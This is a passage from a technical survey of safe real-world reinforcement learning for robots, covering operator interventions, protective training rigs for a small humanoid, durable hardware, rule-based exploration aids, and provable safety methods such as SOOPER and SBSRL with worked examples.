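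Much of the remaining human knowledge is now in the program. Somebody has to write the movements for each task and set up the cameras to locate the objects. Some new methods still rely on an operator. *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins with 20 demonstrations per task and continues with corrections made with a SpaceMouse.

Lin and colleagues keep the human override outside the scheduler, as a safety measure that can interrupt any of the three choices. This seems right, because the scheduler has learned only what helps with the task, but it means a person still has to be present.

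### Watching for an hour, acting for half a minute

At an intervention rate of 0.77%, the operator is in control for about 28 seconds in an hour. The rate leaves out the other 59 and a half minutes, when the operator is still working. Those minutes may also be harder than the ones spent steering. HIL-SERL's operator steers constantly at first and so already has a hand on the SpaceMouse, whereas someone who has had nothing to do for 20 minutes is likely to have stopped watching when the arm moves toward the camera stand. Automation removes the frequent, harmless interventions and leaves the rare, urgent ones, which the operator has practiced least.

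Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take breaks while the learner is far from any danger, with software to call them back in time. They added that this software must never miss a new kind of danger. The person was needed in the first place because no such near-perfect detector was available.

Even an attentive operator takes time to react. The overseer in Pong took 0.8 seconds per decision, and Saunders and colleagues assume that nobody can do better than 0.1 seconds. In 0.8 seconds, HIL-SERL's policy takes eight actions. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 8 cm in that time, so the delay is acceptable if the arm is drifting towards the edge of the table but too long if it is 1 cm above a memory module. At 1 m per second, the arm travels 80 cm, which is roughly its whole reach.

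Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical in the Jenga task, because each attempt lasts two seconds and depends on a crack of the whip. Instead, they gave the robot 30 demonstrations in advance, and a person judged each attempt afterwards. Training took 10,000 steps, or 500 attempts, and nobody could have stopped any of them halfway.

Legged robots are in a similar position. If the A1's legs give way at a torso height of 30 cm, the torso takes √(2 × 0.2 / 9.8) ≈ 0.2 seconds to drop 20 cm to the limit Yang and colleagues used for a fall. A real fall usually takes a little longer because the legs still resist, but in that time the operator would have to notice it, decide what to do and control twelve joints. In the walking experiments described so far, people helped after falls but didn't prevent them by remote control.

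Slowing the robot down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their games, works for an arm pushing a block but not for a robot that is falling. An emergency stop doesn't help a two-legged robot either, because the robot collapses if it loses power mid-step.

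## A humanoid supported by a robot arm, and other hardware built to survive mistakes

An operator can't react fast enough to catch a falling humanoid, but a rope already attached to it can stop the fall. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a small humanoid from a robot arm that supports it, catches it and lifts it back onto its feet. A rig like this limits the damage when the robot makes a mistake, so the robot doesn't need a safety critic to predict which actions are dangerous.

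### Why two legs are harder than four

Hu and colleagues point out that adaptation methods for quadrupeds rely on the robot's natural stability to start collecting data on hardware, whereas a humanoid can fall or break at its first bad step. Their humanoid also has 30 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) to control, compared with 12 on the Unitree A1. Lupu and colleagues considered a walking humanoid when planning their ant, but rejected it because the manual resets would have been too burdensome.

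Bloesch, Humplik and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Real Robot Learning in the Wild*, taught a small two-legged robot to walk by training on hardware with little human help. To their knowledge, this was the first time a deep neural network had learned two-legged walking that way. They collected the data with two robots in different places. Hu and colleagues describe the small robot as much simpler than their own.

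During training, a humanoid usually hangs from a gantry, a fixed frame that prevents hard falls but limits where the robot can go. The gantry also pulls the robot off balance when it strays, so a half-trained policy falls even more often.

### An arm that gives way sideways

The humanoid, ToddlerBot, is 56 cm tall, weighs 3.4 kg and costs less than $6,000. Four ropes connect its shoulders to a UR5, the same kind of industrial arm that moved balls between bins in the *DayDreamer* experiments. The ropes are elastic, so they don't jerk the robot when they tighten. A sensor at the end of the arm measures the forces on it.

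When the humanoid pulls the arm forwards or sideways, the arm moves in that direction, a technique called *admittance control*. The computer sets the arm's height directly, and the robot's pull doesn't change it, so the ropes keep the robot upright wherever it steps.

A treadmill keeps the robot within the arm's reach. However, a robot walking on a treadmill barely moves relative to the room, so the usual reward for forward speed would be close to zero. The system uses the speed of the belt instead, and sets that speed by

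v = 0.1 + 0.2 · F − 5 · ψ

where F is the forward force on the arm in newtons and ψ is the pitch of the torso in radians. If the humanoid walks faster than the belt, it pulls on the ropes. A pull of 0.25 newtons raises the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.15 m per second. A forward lean of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, cancels this increase (assuming the usual sign for pitch), which should stop the robot from earning reward just by leaning into the ropes. The belt never goes faster than 0.24 m per second.

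The reward is highest when the belt runs at the target speed:

r = exp(−100 · (v − v_target)²)

With a target of 0.15 m per second, the robot earns 1 point at exactly that speed, 0.78 at 0.10 and 0.37 at 0.05.

An attempt ends when the torso pitches too far or the sensor measures a large horizontal force. The arm then lifts the humanoid and prepares it for the next attempt, so nobody has to pick it up.

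### Lowering the robot by two centimetres

Over 50,000 steps, the arm gradually descends by 2 cm. An elastic rope pulls less when it is less stretched, so the humanoid has to carry more and more of its own weight, and by the end of training the support is close to zero. If the four ropes together pulled with 500 newtons per metre of stretch (an invented figure), lowering the arm by 2 cm would remove 10 newtons of support, almost a third of the humanoid's weight of about 33 newtons.

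Hu and colleagues compared this schedule with two fixed heights. When the arm was always high, the reward rose very quickly because the humanoid used the support, but the reward collapsed when they lowered the arm for the test. When the arm was low from the start, the robot often fell early on and collected poor data. They also tried an arm that didn't give way horizontally, which often dragged the humanoid backwards.

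The result with the high arm points to a risk with any protective rig. The learning algorithm can't distinguish forces from the robot's legs from forces supplied by equipment that will later be removed, so the robot will learn to rely on both.

### Twenty minutes of walking practice

Hu and colleagues trained the walking policy in 1,000 simulations with different friction, joint damping and body mass. The policy also received an input, z, a list of numbers that encodes the physics of each simulation. They then searched for a single z that worked well across all the simulations and used it as the starting point on hardware.

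On the real robot, they froze the policy network and adjusted only z and a new critic. Changing z adjusts a walk the network has already learned, which probably keeps exploration milder than changing the whole network would. When they fine-tuned a whole network, its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

After 20 minutes of training on hardware, the humanoid walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy straight from simulation. The researchers also tested how steadily it walked at 0.15 m per second, with three training runs per version:

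| Version | Torso pitch | Vertical force on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.0° | 0.95 N |
| z not adjusted on hardware | 3.7° | 3.65 N |
| Separate correction policy instead of z | 5.5° | 2.32 N |
| Arm always high in training | 7.2° | 2.40 N |
| Arm always low in training | 6.4° | 3.24 N |
| Arm fixed horizontally in training | 8.9° | 2.30 N |

The difference in pitch between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, because the full system varied a lot from run to run. The difference in force is clearer. The full system put a load on the ropes equal to about 3% of the robot's weight, compared with 11% without training on hardware.

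These tests kept the ropes attached, so they don't show how often the humanoid would fall without the ropes. The reported results also omit how many times the arm had to catch the humanoid during training, which would be the best measure of what the rig prevented.

### Fifteen minutes of swinging, from scratch

In the second task, the humanoid hangs from the arm and has 20 seconds to swing as high as it can by moving its legs. Hu and colleagues chose this task because the ropes are hard to simulate, and they trained the policy entirely on hardware. They simplified the task by letting the policy move only the hips, knees and ankles forwards and backwards, with both legs moving identically, so it controls three movements instead of 30.

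The reward again comes from the force sensor. The system finds the main rhythm in the last 1,000 force readings and measures its strength, A:

r = exp(−0.005 · (A − A_target)²)

The target is the force expected from a 30-degree swing, m · g · θ ≈ 3.5 × 9.8 × 0.52 ≈ 18 newtons. A swing that produces 8 newtons earns 0.61 points.

The arm also helps the robot learn. During some parts of the training, it moves 5 cm back and forth in time with the swing to make it bigger. In another version, it moves against the swing. The robot learned better with either movement than with a stationary arm, and best when the arm made the swing bigger. Hu and colleagues think the critic learns from this help what a good swing looks like, so the policy can get back to it quickly when the help stops.

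The humanoid learned a regular swing within 15 minutes, starting with a critic that was already trained. The researchers had first trained a policy and a critic on the robot and stored 50,000 steps of mediocre swinging. They trained the critic further on this data, then started again with that critic and a new policy. All the experience came from the real robot, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 15 minutes include the first round of training. The robot improved more slowly without the pretrained critic than in any other version.

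The humanoid learned one task without simulation, in which it hung from ropes and couldn't fall, so balance didn't matter. To learn to walk, it had to start training in simulation, even with the rig. The experiments show that a rig makes practice on a humanoid manageable, but not that it can replace simulation for learning to balance.

### What changes with a full-size humanoid

Hu and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it is too light to do much damage to itself or its surroundings, so it can train unattended. Its motors can also run for over an hour without overheating. The UR5 arm can lift 5 kg, only a little more than the humanoid weighs.

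A larger robot releases much more energy when it falls. If the 3.4 kg ToddlerBot has its centre of mass 28 cm above the floor, a fall releases 3.4 × 9.8 × 0.28 ≈ 9 joules. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 90 cm would release about 530 joules, more than 50 times as much. It would probably also cost more to buy and repair.

Hu and colleagues suggest using an industrial arm (some can lift 600 kg) or a bridge crane with force sensing. A crane could follow the humanoid across a large floor, so the humanoid wouldn't need a treadmill. This seems feasible, but they haven't tested it. A machine that can lift a full-size humanoid can also seriously injure somebody, so it would need its own safety system.

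Other researchers try to make falls less harmful. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) dresses a humanoid in protective material and trains it to fall in a controlled way. Reinforcement learning alone didn't find useful ways of falling, so an expert wearing the same material demonstrated them. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a policy that turns a Unitree G1 onto its side as it falls, cushions the impact with the arms and then stands the robot up. Like the protective policy in *SafeFall*, these policies learn in simulation, so a humanoid that relies on them for protection while learning to walk still depends on a simulator.

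A humanoid can also explore more gently. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) adds slow, smooth changes to the movement the robot has to copy, rather than random noise to its motor commands, and relies on a policy trained in simulation to keep the robot balanced. With this method, a G1 adapted to carrying a 2 kg bucket of water and to a damaged arm motor. According to the paper, reinforcement learning without a world model is still unstable for humanoids when real data is limited.

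### A joystick robot that ran for weeks

Protective hardware is much cheaper when the robot doesn't have to balance. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari games with an ordinary joystick. A camera films a small screen, a computer chooses one of 18 joystick commands, and three motors carry it out. The rig costs less than $1,000. Each command moves the motors to positions the builders set in advance, so even random exploration can't produce an extreme movement.

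The robot still broke repeatedly during development. Screws came loose, so the team glued the threads. The plastic gears in the motors wore out, so they bought motors with metal gears. Then a plastic part that connects a motor to the rest of the robot broke, and they replaced it with a metal one.

Once the robot was strong enough, the joystick wore out. This surprised the researchers, since people use these joysticks for long periods without trouble. The robot's jerky movement caused the wear, so they adjusted the motor controllers to react less abruptly to position errors and to build up force if an error persisted. The movement became smoother, but a blocked motor now kept pushing harder until its current spiked and somebody had to restart it.

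The final fix was a *high-current reflex*, a program that constantly checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1.2 amps, the program makes the motor's present position its new target and switches off its torque for a millisecond. The reflex doesn't depend on the game or the policy. Javed and colleagues suggest adding reflexes like this to other robots so that a learner can't damage them.

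With these changes, the robot learned six games in repeated runs of five and a half hours each, about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The team also reports weeks of continuous use without a mechanical failure. This is good evidence that careful design can make hardware survive exploration. However, a mistake by the policy usually loses only points in a game, and the game restarts automatically.

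### An identical robot that missed the ball

Javed and colleagues then trained policies for six hours on one robot and ran them on a second, identically built robot with its own joystick. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but consistently missed it by a small margin, because the game depends on precise timing.

In two of the games, the researchers let the policy continue learning on the second robot, and its performance improved. This supports training a policy on the robot that will use it. If two robots built to the same design differ this much, a simulator probably differs even more from either one, although the researchers didn't test that.

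The result suggests that a recovery policy or safety critic like those in earlier sections may work on one robot but trigger slightly too late on another of the same design. The experiments did not measure this, but a small timing error that loses a point in Pong could also let a robot fall.

### Rules from a single demonstration

A robot arm can sometimes manage without a rig or an operator. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe AutoSERL, which replaces most of the interventions in HIL-SERL with geometric rules. It needs no second robot or special safety hardware. A person demonstrates the task once, for example by inserting a plug, and marks two points on the path: a safe point to return to and a later point where the object is in stable contact with its target. Training then uses these rules:

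1. The system compares the gripper's position with a section of the demonstrated path, which slides forward during the attempt. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, the system moves it to within 5 mm of the point, unless this would take it backwards.
2. If the gripper makes less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps while it is between the two marked points, the system assumes it is stuck. It moves the gripper to the safe point and replays the demonstration as far as the second point.
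3. When the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off both kinds of help for the rest of the training.

Liu and colleagues measured how long it took to reach 50 successes in 50 trials:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 min | 6 min |
| Insert a plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
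| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

SERL, an earlier system without interventions, failed every trial on four of the tasks after the same training time as AutoSERL, even though it started with 20 demonstrations. AutoSERL's finished policy also completed the plug task in 54 steps, compared with 99 in one demonstration.

Each rule depends on the others. Without the replay, the robot did worse than SERL because the first rule kept guiding it close to the socket, where it got stuck. When the help never switched off, the success rate on the drawer task rose and then fell. Similarly, the humanoid did badly after training with too much support.

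AutoSERL still depends partly on people, because somebody judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The comparison with HIL-SERL used the same starting positions every time. In later tests by Lin and colleagues, AutoSERL did worse than HIL-SERL and still needed some human control.

The rules also protect only partly against collisions. The demonstrated path avoids obstacles, so pulling the gripper back to it usually avoids them too. But if somebody leaves a mug on that path, the system may steer the gripper into it. The small workspace probably does more to prevent damage. In the plug task, the gripper could move only 3 cm to either side and rotate about half a degree.

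### People, fragile objects and places without a rig

The ropes, the metal gears and the replayed demonstrations all let the robot try a bad action and learn from the result. This works well when the researchers can choose a light robot, a tough object and an empty room. Lupu and colleagues say that random exploration must not damage the robot. Oversized motors and restricted joints were enough for their ant, but they warn that more complex robots could need much more work.

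A robot's ability to survive a collision doesn't protect a person it hits. The high-current reflex, for example, reacts only after a motor has met resistance. If that resistance is somebody's finger, a machine much stronger than the joystick robot may already have injured it. A fence would keep people away during training, but then the robot couldn't practise handing them things or working next to them.

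Fragile objects pose a similar problem. Strengthening the Atari robot didn't protect its joystick, which lasted only after the researchers made the robot's movements gentler. A single hard squeeze can break a glass, however strong the arm's gears are.

Some tasks also can't be moved to a rig. ToddlerBot's treadmill is flat and slow, and Hu and colleagues had to design and tune the training schedule for each task by hand. A humanoid that has to climb the stairs of a particular building could practise on a copy with a crane overhead, but the real stairs would differ from the copy, and the Atari policies got worse after a much smaller change. The robot might adapt if it kept learning on the real stairs, but it would have to do so without the crane.

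## Learning that starts from a safe policy, and what its guarantees require

Before a humanoid robot practises on a real staircase with no overhead crane to catch it, engineers need some assurance that its first step won't topple it. The robot has not yet collected any data of its own that could provide this assurance.

Suppose a toy car stands with its front wheels at the edge of a table, and the learner knows nothing about the motor. A positive throttle command may drive the car forwards or, if two wires are swapped, backwards, so the first command could send the car over the edge whether it is positive or negative. Doing nothing keeps the car on the table but teaches the learner nothing. A very small command would be a good compromise only if small commands cause small movements, which is already an assumption about the car.

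Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the robot moves. Every guarantee of safe learning therefore depends on prior knowledge and fails if that knowledge is wrong.

### Growing a region known to be safe

An older approach starts in a small region where the robot is known to be safe and expands that region as data comes in. Wendl and colleagues trace this to safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a handful of controller settings. It has worked on real hardware but typically ignores how one action affects the next. In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the idea to robots that choose a sequence of actions.

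Their proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls at every step while the controller is doing its job, like the height of a marble rolling down the inside of a bowl. In outline, the region grows like this:

1. Engineers supply a controller that works close to a resting position, for example with a pendulum within 5 degrees of upright.
2. A model learned from data predicts the robot's motion, with a margin of error.
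3. The safe region contains the states from which the function would fall even in the worst case within that margin.
4. The robot tries actions inside the region. The new data shrink the margin, and the region may expand to 10 degrees.

According to Wendl and colleagues, the 2017 method had to divide the possible states into a grid and relied on a manual reset at every time step. With ten divisions per number, the grid has 100 cells for a pendulum described by an angle and a speed, ten million for a race car described by seven numbers, and 10^60 for ToddlerBot, which has 30 joint positions and 30 joint speeds.

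### Returning to the prior before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, checks before each action whether a cautious prior policy could still finish the run within the safety budget. It doesn't map the safe region. For a car that has to drive round obstacles, the prior policy might take a slow, wide route.

The system also learns a world model, a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. At step t the learner proposes an action a, and the car carries it out only if

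(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here d is the budget, and Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the prior for the rest of the run. The prediction includes a penalty wherever the world model is uncertain. If the total reaches d, the robot takes the prior's action instead.

In a made-up example with a budget of 10 and no discounting (γ = 1), the car has used 3 when the learner proposes to cut close to an obstacle. The world model predicts a further cost of 4, plus a penalty of 5 because the car has hardly ever driven there. The total is 12, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. A few runs later, the car has collected data nearby and the penalty is down to 1. The total is now 8, so the car may take the shortcut.

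The takeover rules of Recovery RL and its relatives look similar but have no proof. The proof here works because, after each permitted action, the robot can still switch to the prior at the next step and finish within the budget, even under a pessimistic prediction.

The learner practises in the world model. Each run ends as soon as the check would switch control to the prior, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. The learner can therefore gain only by finding behaviour that earns more than the prior without triggering the switch. When the researchers removed these early endings in simulation, the learner kept incurring high costs. A bonus for uncertainty also steers it towards situations where new data would lower the surcharge.

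### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every training episode, including the first. Another shows that the total reward lost during training, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks.

Both results need the following:

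- The random disturbances are independent from one step to the next and follow a bell curve.
- Similar states and actions lead to similar movements, rewards and costs, and the designers know how quickly these can change.
- The robot's motion is smooth enough for a kernel model, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases, and the designers know an upper limit B on its complexity.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every description of the robot's motion that the designers consider possible at the outset, from the usual starting positions.
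- The true motion stays within the world model's margin of error throughout training.

The fourth condition contains most of the safety knowledge. The others let the learner depart from the prior without losing its protection.

### A race car among tyres

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each prior in a simulator with different physics from the test simulator. The car's prior, for instance, was trained on a model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground. Over five seeds per task, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1.

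A prior that only brakes would be simpler to build. In one simulated navigation task, it kept the robot within the budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a prior that could reach a goal.

The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the budget, and the final policy earned about twice the prior's reward.

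The paper reports accumulated cost rather than the number of times the car hit a tyre. Each tyre contact adds the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so a bump at half the speed adds a quarter as much, and a run can stay within the budget despite several gentle bumps. This measure is sensible for a toy car and a tyre, but readers can't work out the number of collisions from it.

The prior came from a different place in each set of experiments:

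| Experiment | What the prior learned from |
|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | a simulator with altered physics |
| Simulated navigation from stored data | 2 million recorded steps in a simulator |
| Real car, first test | a physics simulator of the car |
| Real car, second test | 25,000 real steps, roughly ten minutes of driving |

In the last row's test, the car again improved while staying within its budget. This test still relied on a simulator indirectly, because the policy that drove the car during the ten minutes of data collection was the simulator-trained one from the first test. A person with a remote control could perhaps have collected similar data, since the theorem doesn't depend on where the prior comes from, but nobody tried this with the car.

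### One bad prediction is enough to reject a plan

Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue that penalties for uncertainty can make a learner too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, samples a set of complete models of the robot's motion that are plausible given the data, then looks for a policy that stays within the budget under every model in the set.

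Suppose there are three models and a budget of 15. Models A and B assume that the car's tyres grip well, while model C assumes a slippery floor. The invented figures are the predicted costs of two ways to drive round an obstacle:

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn late | 2 | 5 | 23 | 10 |
| Turn early | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

A method that used the average would accept the late turn. SBSRL rejects it because model C predicts a slide into the tyres. The car turns early instead, and the run provides data on the grip. If the floor turns out not to be slippery, the method corrects model C towards what the car has experienced. Its prediction for the late turn might then fall to 12, and the plan becomes available. (The version with a proof also subtracts a small margin from the budget.)

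SBSRL applies this test when it chooses the policy for the next episode. Its algorithm does not check each action before the car takes it and has no prior policy to fall back on, so if all the models are wrong about a corner, the car will follow the bad policy through the whole corner.

The method also requires each policy to pass through enough uncertain situations to be informative. This requirement has no effect when the most rewarding policy already meets it. Learning stops once no safe policy is informative enough, and the resulting policy is provably close to the best one reachable through a continuous series of safe changes. The learner won't find any better policy that can be reached only by passing through unsafe ones.

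The guarantee needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. The number of samples M that ensures this is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−k · (B²/2 + φ)))

where k is the number of values that describe the robot's state, δ is the accepted chance of failure, B is again the limit on complexity, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. For a car with k = 7, δ = 0.05 and invented values of 1 for B and φ, M is about 109,000. If B is 2, it is about 4 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst case and say that far fewer samples work in practice.

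The experiments used 30 samples for two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the budget, except for small violations by one of its three sampling variants on the cart task. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks.

The experiment on the real race car used five neural networks as the models and consisted of three runs of 75 training episodes each. The cost budget was 15, chosen to allow light contact with the tyres. On average, the cost stayed within this budget while the reward rose above the prior's. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. The paper states that its theorems don't apply to the neural-network version, so the test supports the rule of checking every model but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

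This test also began with 25,000 real steps, which the researchers collected using a policy they describe only as safe but suboptimal. In their larger simulated tests, the policy that collected the initial data could be unsafe. On a real robot, such a policy could cause accidents during data collection, even if the learning afterwards were flawless.

### A physics-based teacher for a quadruped

Prior knowledge can also take the form of equations. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, tested such a system on a Unitree A1, the quadruped from the walking experiments. A deep reinforcement learning agent, called the student, learns the task, while a teacher controller computed from a physics model deals only with safety. A trigger switches control to the teacher when the student's behaviour becomes unsafe.

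The teacher updates its physics model while the robot is running, so it doesn't depend on a fixed description of the ground. The student learns from the teacher's actions as well as its own. Dangerous moments are rare in the stored data. If 1% of the steps were close to a fall, an ordinary batch of 256 would contain only two or three of these. The system adjusts its training batches to compensate.

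Mao and colleagues claim "assured safety" for this design. Yang and colleagues used a similar division of labour, with a physics-based recovery controller that also protected an A1, and still recorded a few falls on their hardest task. For the assurance to hold on hardware, the teacher must be able to rescue the robot from every state in which the trigger activates it. Engineers know the A1's mass and leg lengths well, but whether gravel will hold a foot is much harder to model.

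The project's other experiments used a simulated Unitree Go2 and a cart-pole system, and the A1 tests included a comparison with policies transferred from simulation.

### A robot that a person wears

A soft exosuit is a fabric garment whose actuators help the wearer walk, so a bad action directly affects the wearer's body. Zhong, Yumbla and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for one without a simulator in *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Physical Robot Device for Assisted Human Walking*. Soft materials are difficult to model, the actuators respond with a delay, and people walk differently from one another and from one minute to the next.

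The researchers first recorded people walking without assistance and used the recordings to train a policy to imitate a human expert's choice of control actions. That policy then controlled the suit on a new wearer, while a critic and further learning adapted it to the wearer's gait. The first action a wearer felt therefore approximated what an expert would have done, and exploration started from there.

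The method worked on all five participants and reduced their walking effort, and the researchers stress that they didn't cherry-pick the results. This is some of the only evidence on learning while the robot is in contact with a person, but five people are too few to reveal uncommon accidents. The theoretical claims are that learning converges, the system remains stable and the solution is optimal, but none of these limits how often a wearer might stumble.

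Skysong Innovations' *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Soft Exosuit* (2026), a notice offering the controller for licensing, also states that the controller includes safety constraints and works on slopes, but gives no figures. The notice lists five of the study's six authors as inventors, so they may have a financial interest in the controller's success.

Other researchers have simulated a person wearing a robot. *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, a 2024 paper in Nature, trained a hip exoskeleton's controller on models of the human body and the device. It reports that wearers used 24.3% less energy when walking and 15.4% less when climbing stairs. Collins, De Groote, J. Si (presumably Jennie Si of the exosuit study) and colleagues dispute that this solves the problem, in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*.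 So it is fair to say that the soft suit lacks a simulator, but whether simulation can replace experiments on people for wearable robots in general is still contested.

### What "high probability" leaves open

If designers set the accepted chance of failure, δ, at 0.05 and every assumption holds, at most one training project in 20 will have any episode that exceeds its budget. The theorem doesn't limit how bad such an episode can be.

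The designers can make δ smaller, and the mathematics charges surprisingly little for it. In the analysis by Vignola and colleagues, the model's margin of error is proportional to

β = B + √(2 · (Γ + 1 + ln(k/δ)))

where Γ measures how much the data can teach the model, and k and B are as before. With k = 7, B = 1 and Γ = 10 (again invented), β is 6.6 for δ = 0.05 and 7.7 for δ = 0.0001. Accepting one failure in 10,000 instead of one in 20 widens the margin by only about 15%. A very small δ in a paper is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe, because the figure is conditional on the assumptions, and the chance that one of them is false may be far greater.

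The budget also applies to an average, as the Minitaur's tilt limit did. SOOPER partly compensates by tracking how much of the budget is used during each run, but one crash at full speed could exceed the budget before the prior takes over. Both groups list limits on individual states, rather than on totals, as future work.

A guarantee also covers only the hazards that the designers include in the cost function. The cost function for SOOPER's race car penalizes touching tyres and leaving the arena, so the guarantee doesn't cover hitting the foot of someone who steps into the arena.

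### How an assumption fails on a real robot

Contact breaks the assumption that similar actions have similar results. A car that passes 1 mm from a tyre keeps its speed, but one that clips it may stop abruptly. The race car's cost also jumps at the edge of the tyre, from zero to the car's full kinetic energy. The car's good results suggest that the method works despite this, but the theorem does not strictly cover them. A walking robot departs much further from the assumption because it makes and breaks contact at every step.

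Disturbances on hardware are often correlated from one time step to the next. A delayed measurement or a slippery patch of floor can make the model wrong in the same direction for several steps in a row. Vignola and colleagues dealt with the delays by giving the learner its recent observations and commands as well as the current ones, which increased the number of values describing the car from 7 to 45.

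The theory also assumes that the robot's dynamics don't change. Each new episode narrows the range of plausible models, which never widens again. If the car's tyres lose grip after a week, older data may have ruled out the models that now describe it, and the method would make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

Safety layers that correct each command also depend on assumptions. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) improve a layer that weakened every movement near a limit, even movements away from it. Their version weakens only movements toward the limit, so the robot can leave a dangerous area faster. They say the guarantee holds "under the assumption of a perfect model and constraints". In many practical cases, the robot must also have at least as many independent controls as there are limits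 in force at once. A car with only steering and throttle could fail to meet that condition if it got wedged between three obstacles. They tested the new layer only in simulation.

The hardest assumption to check is that the prior policy is safe. If a policy completes 100 runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be 3%, since a policy with that rate has about a 5% chance of finishing 100 runs without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 crash-free runs. A simulator can provide those overnight, but the theorem then requires a limit on the simulator's error in every state the robot might reach, and that error can be measured only in states the robot has already visited.

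## Training in simulation first and finishing on the robot

The clumsiest part of training can happen in simulation, before the real robot moves. Training on the robot then only has to correct what the simulator got wrong. It is still hard to prove in simulation that a policy is safe on the real robot.

### Months of practice in a day

A simulated robot can practice very quickly, and its falls do no damage. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method by Kumar and colleagues, trained a policy for the Unitree A1 on 1.2 billion simulated steps. Smith and colleagues note in *A Walk in the Park* that this is about four and a half months of experience, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day. With this policy, a real A1 walked over many kinds of ground. Rudin and colleagues took 20 minutes to train a simulated ANYmal, a much bigger quadruped, to walk. The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* learned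 to walk in the same time, but it trained and fell in the real world.

The argument for starting in simulation is stronger for larger robots. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies for ANYmal and the Unitree G1 humanoid inside a learned world model. They wanted to do this training on the real robots but used a single simulated robot instead. The policy exploited small errors in the world model, so its predicted performance was too optimistic, and it failed more than 20 times on average. The Minitaur survived 49 falls and flips in one session, but Li and colleagues judged that 20 such failures would harm a real ANYmal or G1. They also had no recovery policy that could return robots of this size to their starting position.

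Even this test began with a world model that had already trained on 6 million simulated steps. Without that pretraining, an untrained policy falls so often that the model learns little from its data. The model then makes chaotic predictions, and the policy trained on them gets worse. Robot arms didn't need the pretraining, probably because an arm doesn't fall over when it makes a mistake.

The finished policies ran on both real robots and kept their balance when disturbed. A policy trained in an accurate simulator without a world model scored the same at following speed commands on hardware, after 10 minutes of training instead of 55. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned training of this kind still performs better overall, and see learned models as most useful where nobody can build an accurate or efficient simulator.

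### Pacing like a dog

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) started training an A1 robot in a simulator and continued on the real robot. They chose two difficult gaits. One was pacing, in which both legs on one side swing forward together, and it was based on a motion-capture recording of a dog. The other was a side-step drawn by an artist.

The robot earned its reward by imitating these movements. Half the weight was on matching the joint angles:

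r = exp( −5 · Σ (q̂ⱼ − qⱼ)² )

where q̂ⱼ is the angle that joint j should have and qⱼ is its actual angle. If all 12 joints are wrong by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the sum is 0.12 and the robot gets 0.55 of the possible 1. If they are wrong by 0.2, it gets only 0.09.

Smith and colleagues avoided starting from scratch not only because of the usual concerns about data and safety, but also because pacing and side-stepping are naturally unstable gaits that need careful balancing. Earlier robots that learned from scratch on hardware were simpler and had learned only very conservative walks. For pacing and side-stepping, the researchers found it crucial to have both a movement to imitate and a policy trained in simulation.

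The training went like this:

1. Each gait trained separately in simulation on flat ground, as did a policy for standing up.
2. The researchers moved the policies to the real A1 and discarded the simulated experience, because the real robot might respond very differently.
3. The robot collected 5,000 steps with the pretrained gait, which takes about two and a half minutes of movement.
4. The same learning algorithm then continued on real data, with the stand-up policy preparing the robot for each new attempt.

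The robot estimated its own speed from a motion sensor and its foot contacts, so it could train on a lawn without motion capture. Outdoors, it chose between pacing forwards and backwards the same way the Minitaur did. A person still occasionally had to move it when it drifted out of the area.

### Learning to stand up by being dropped

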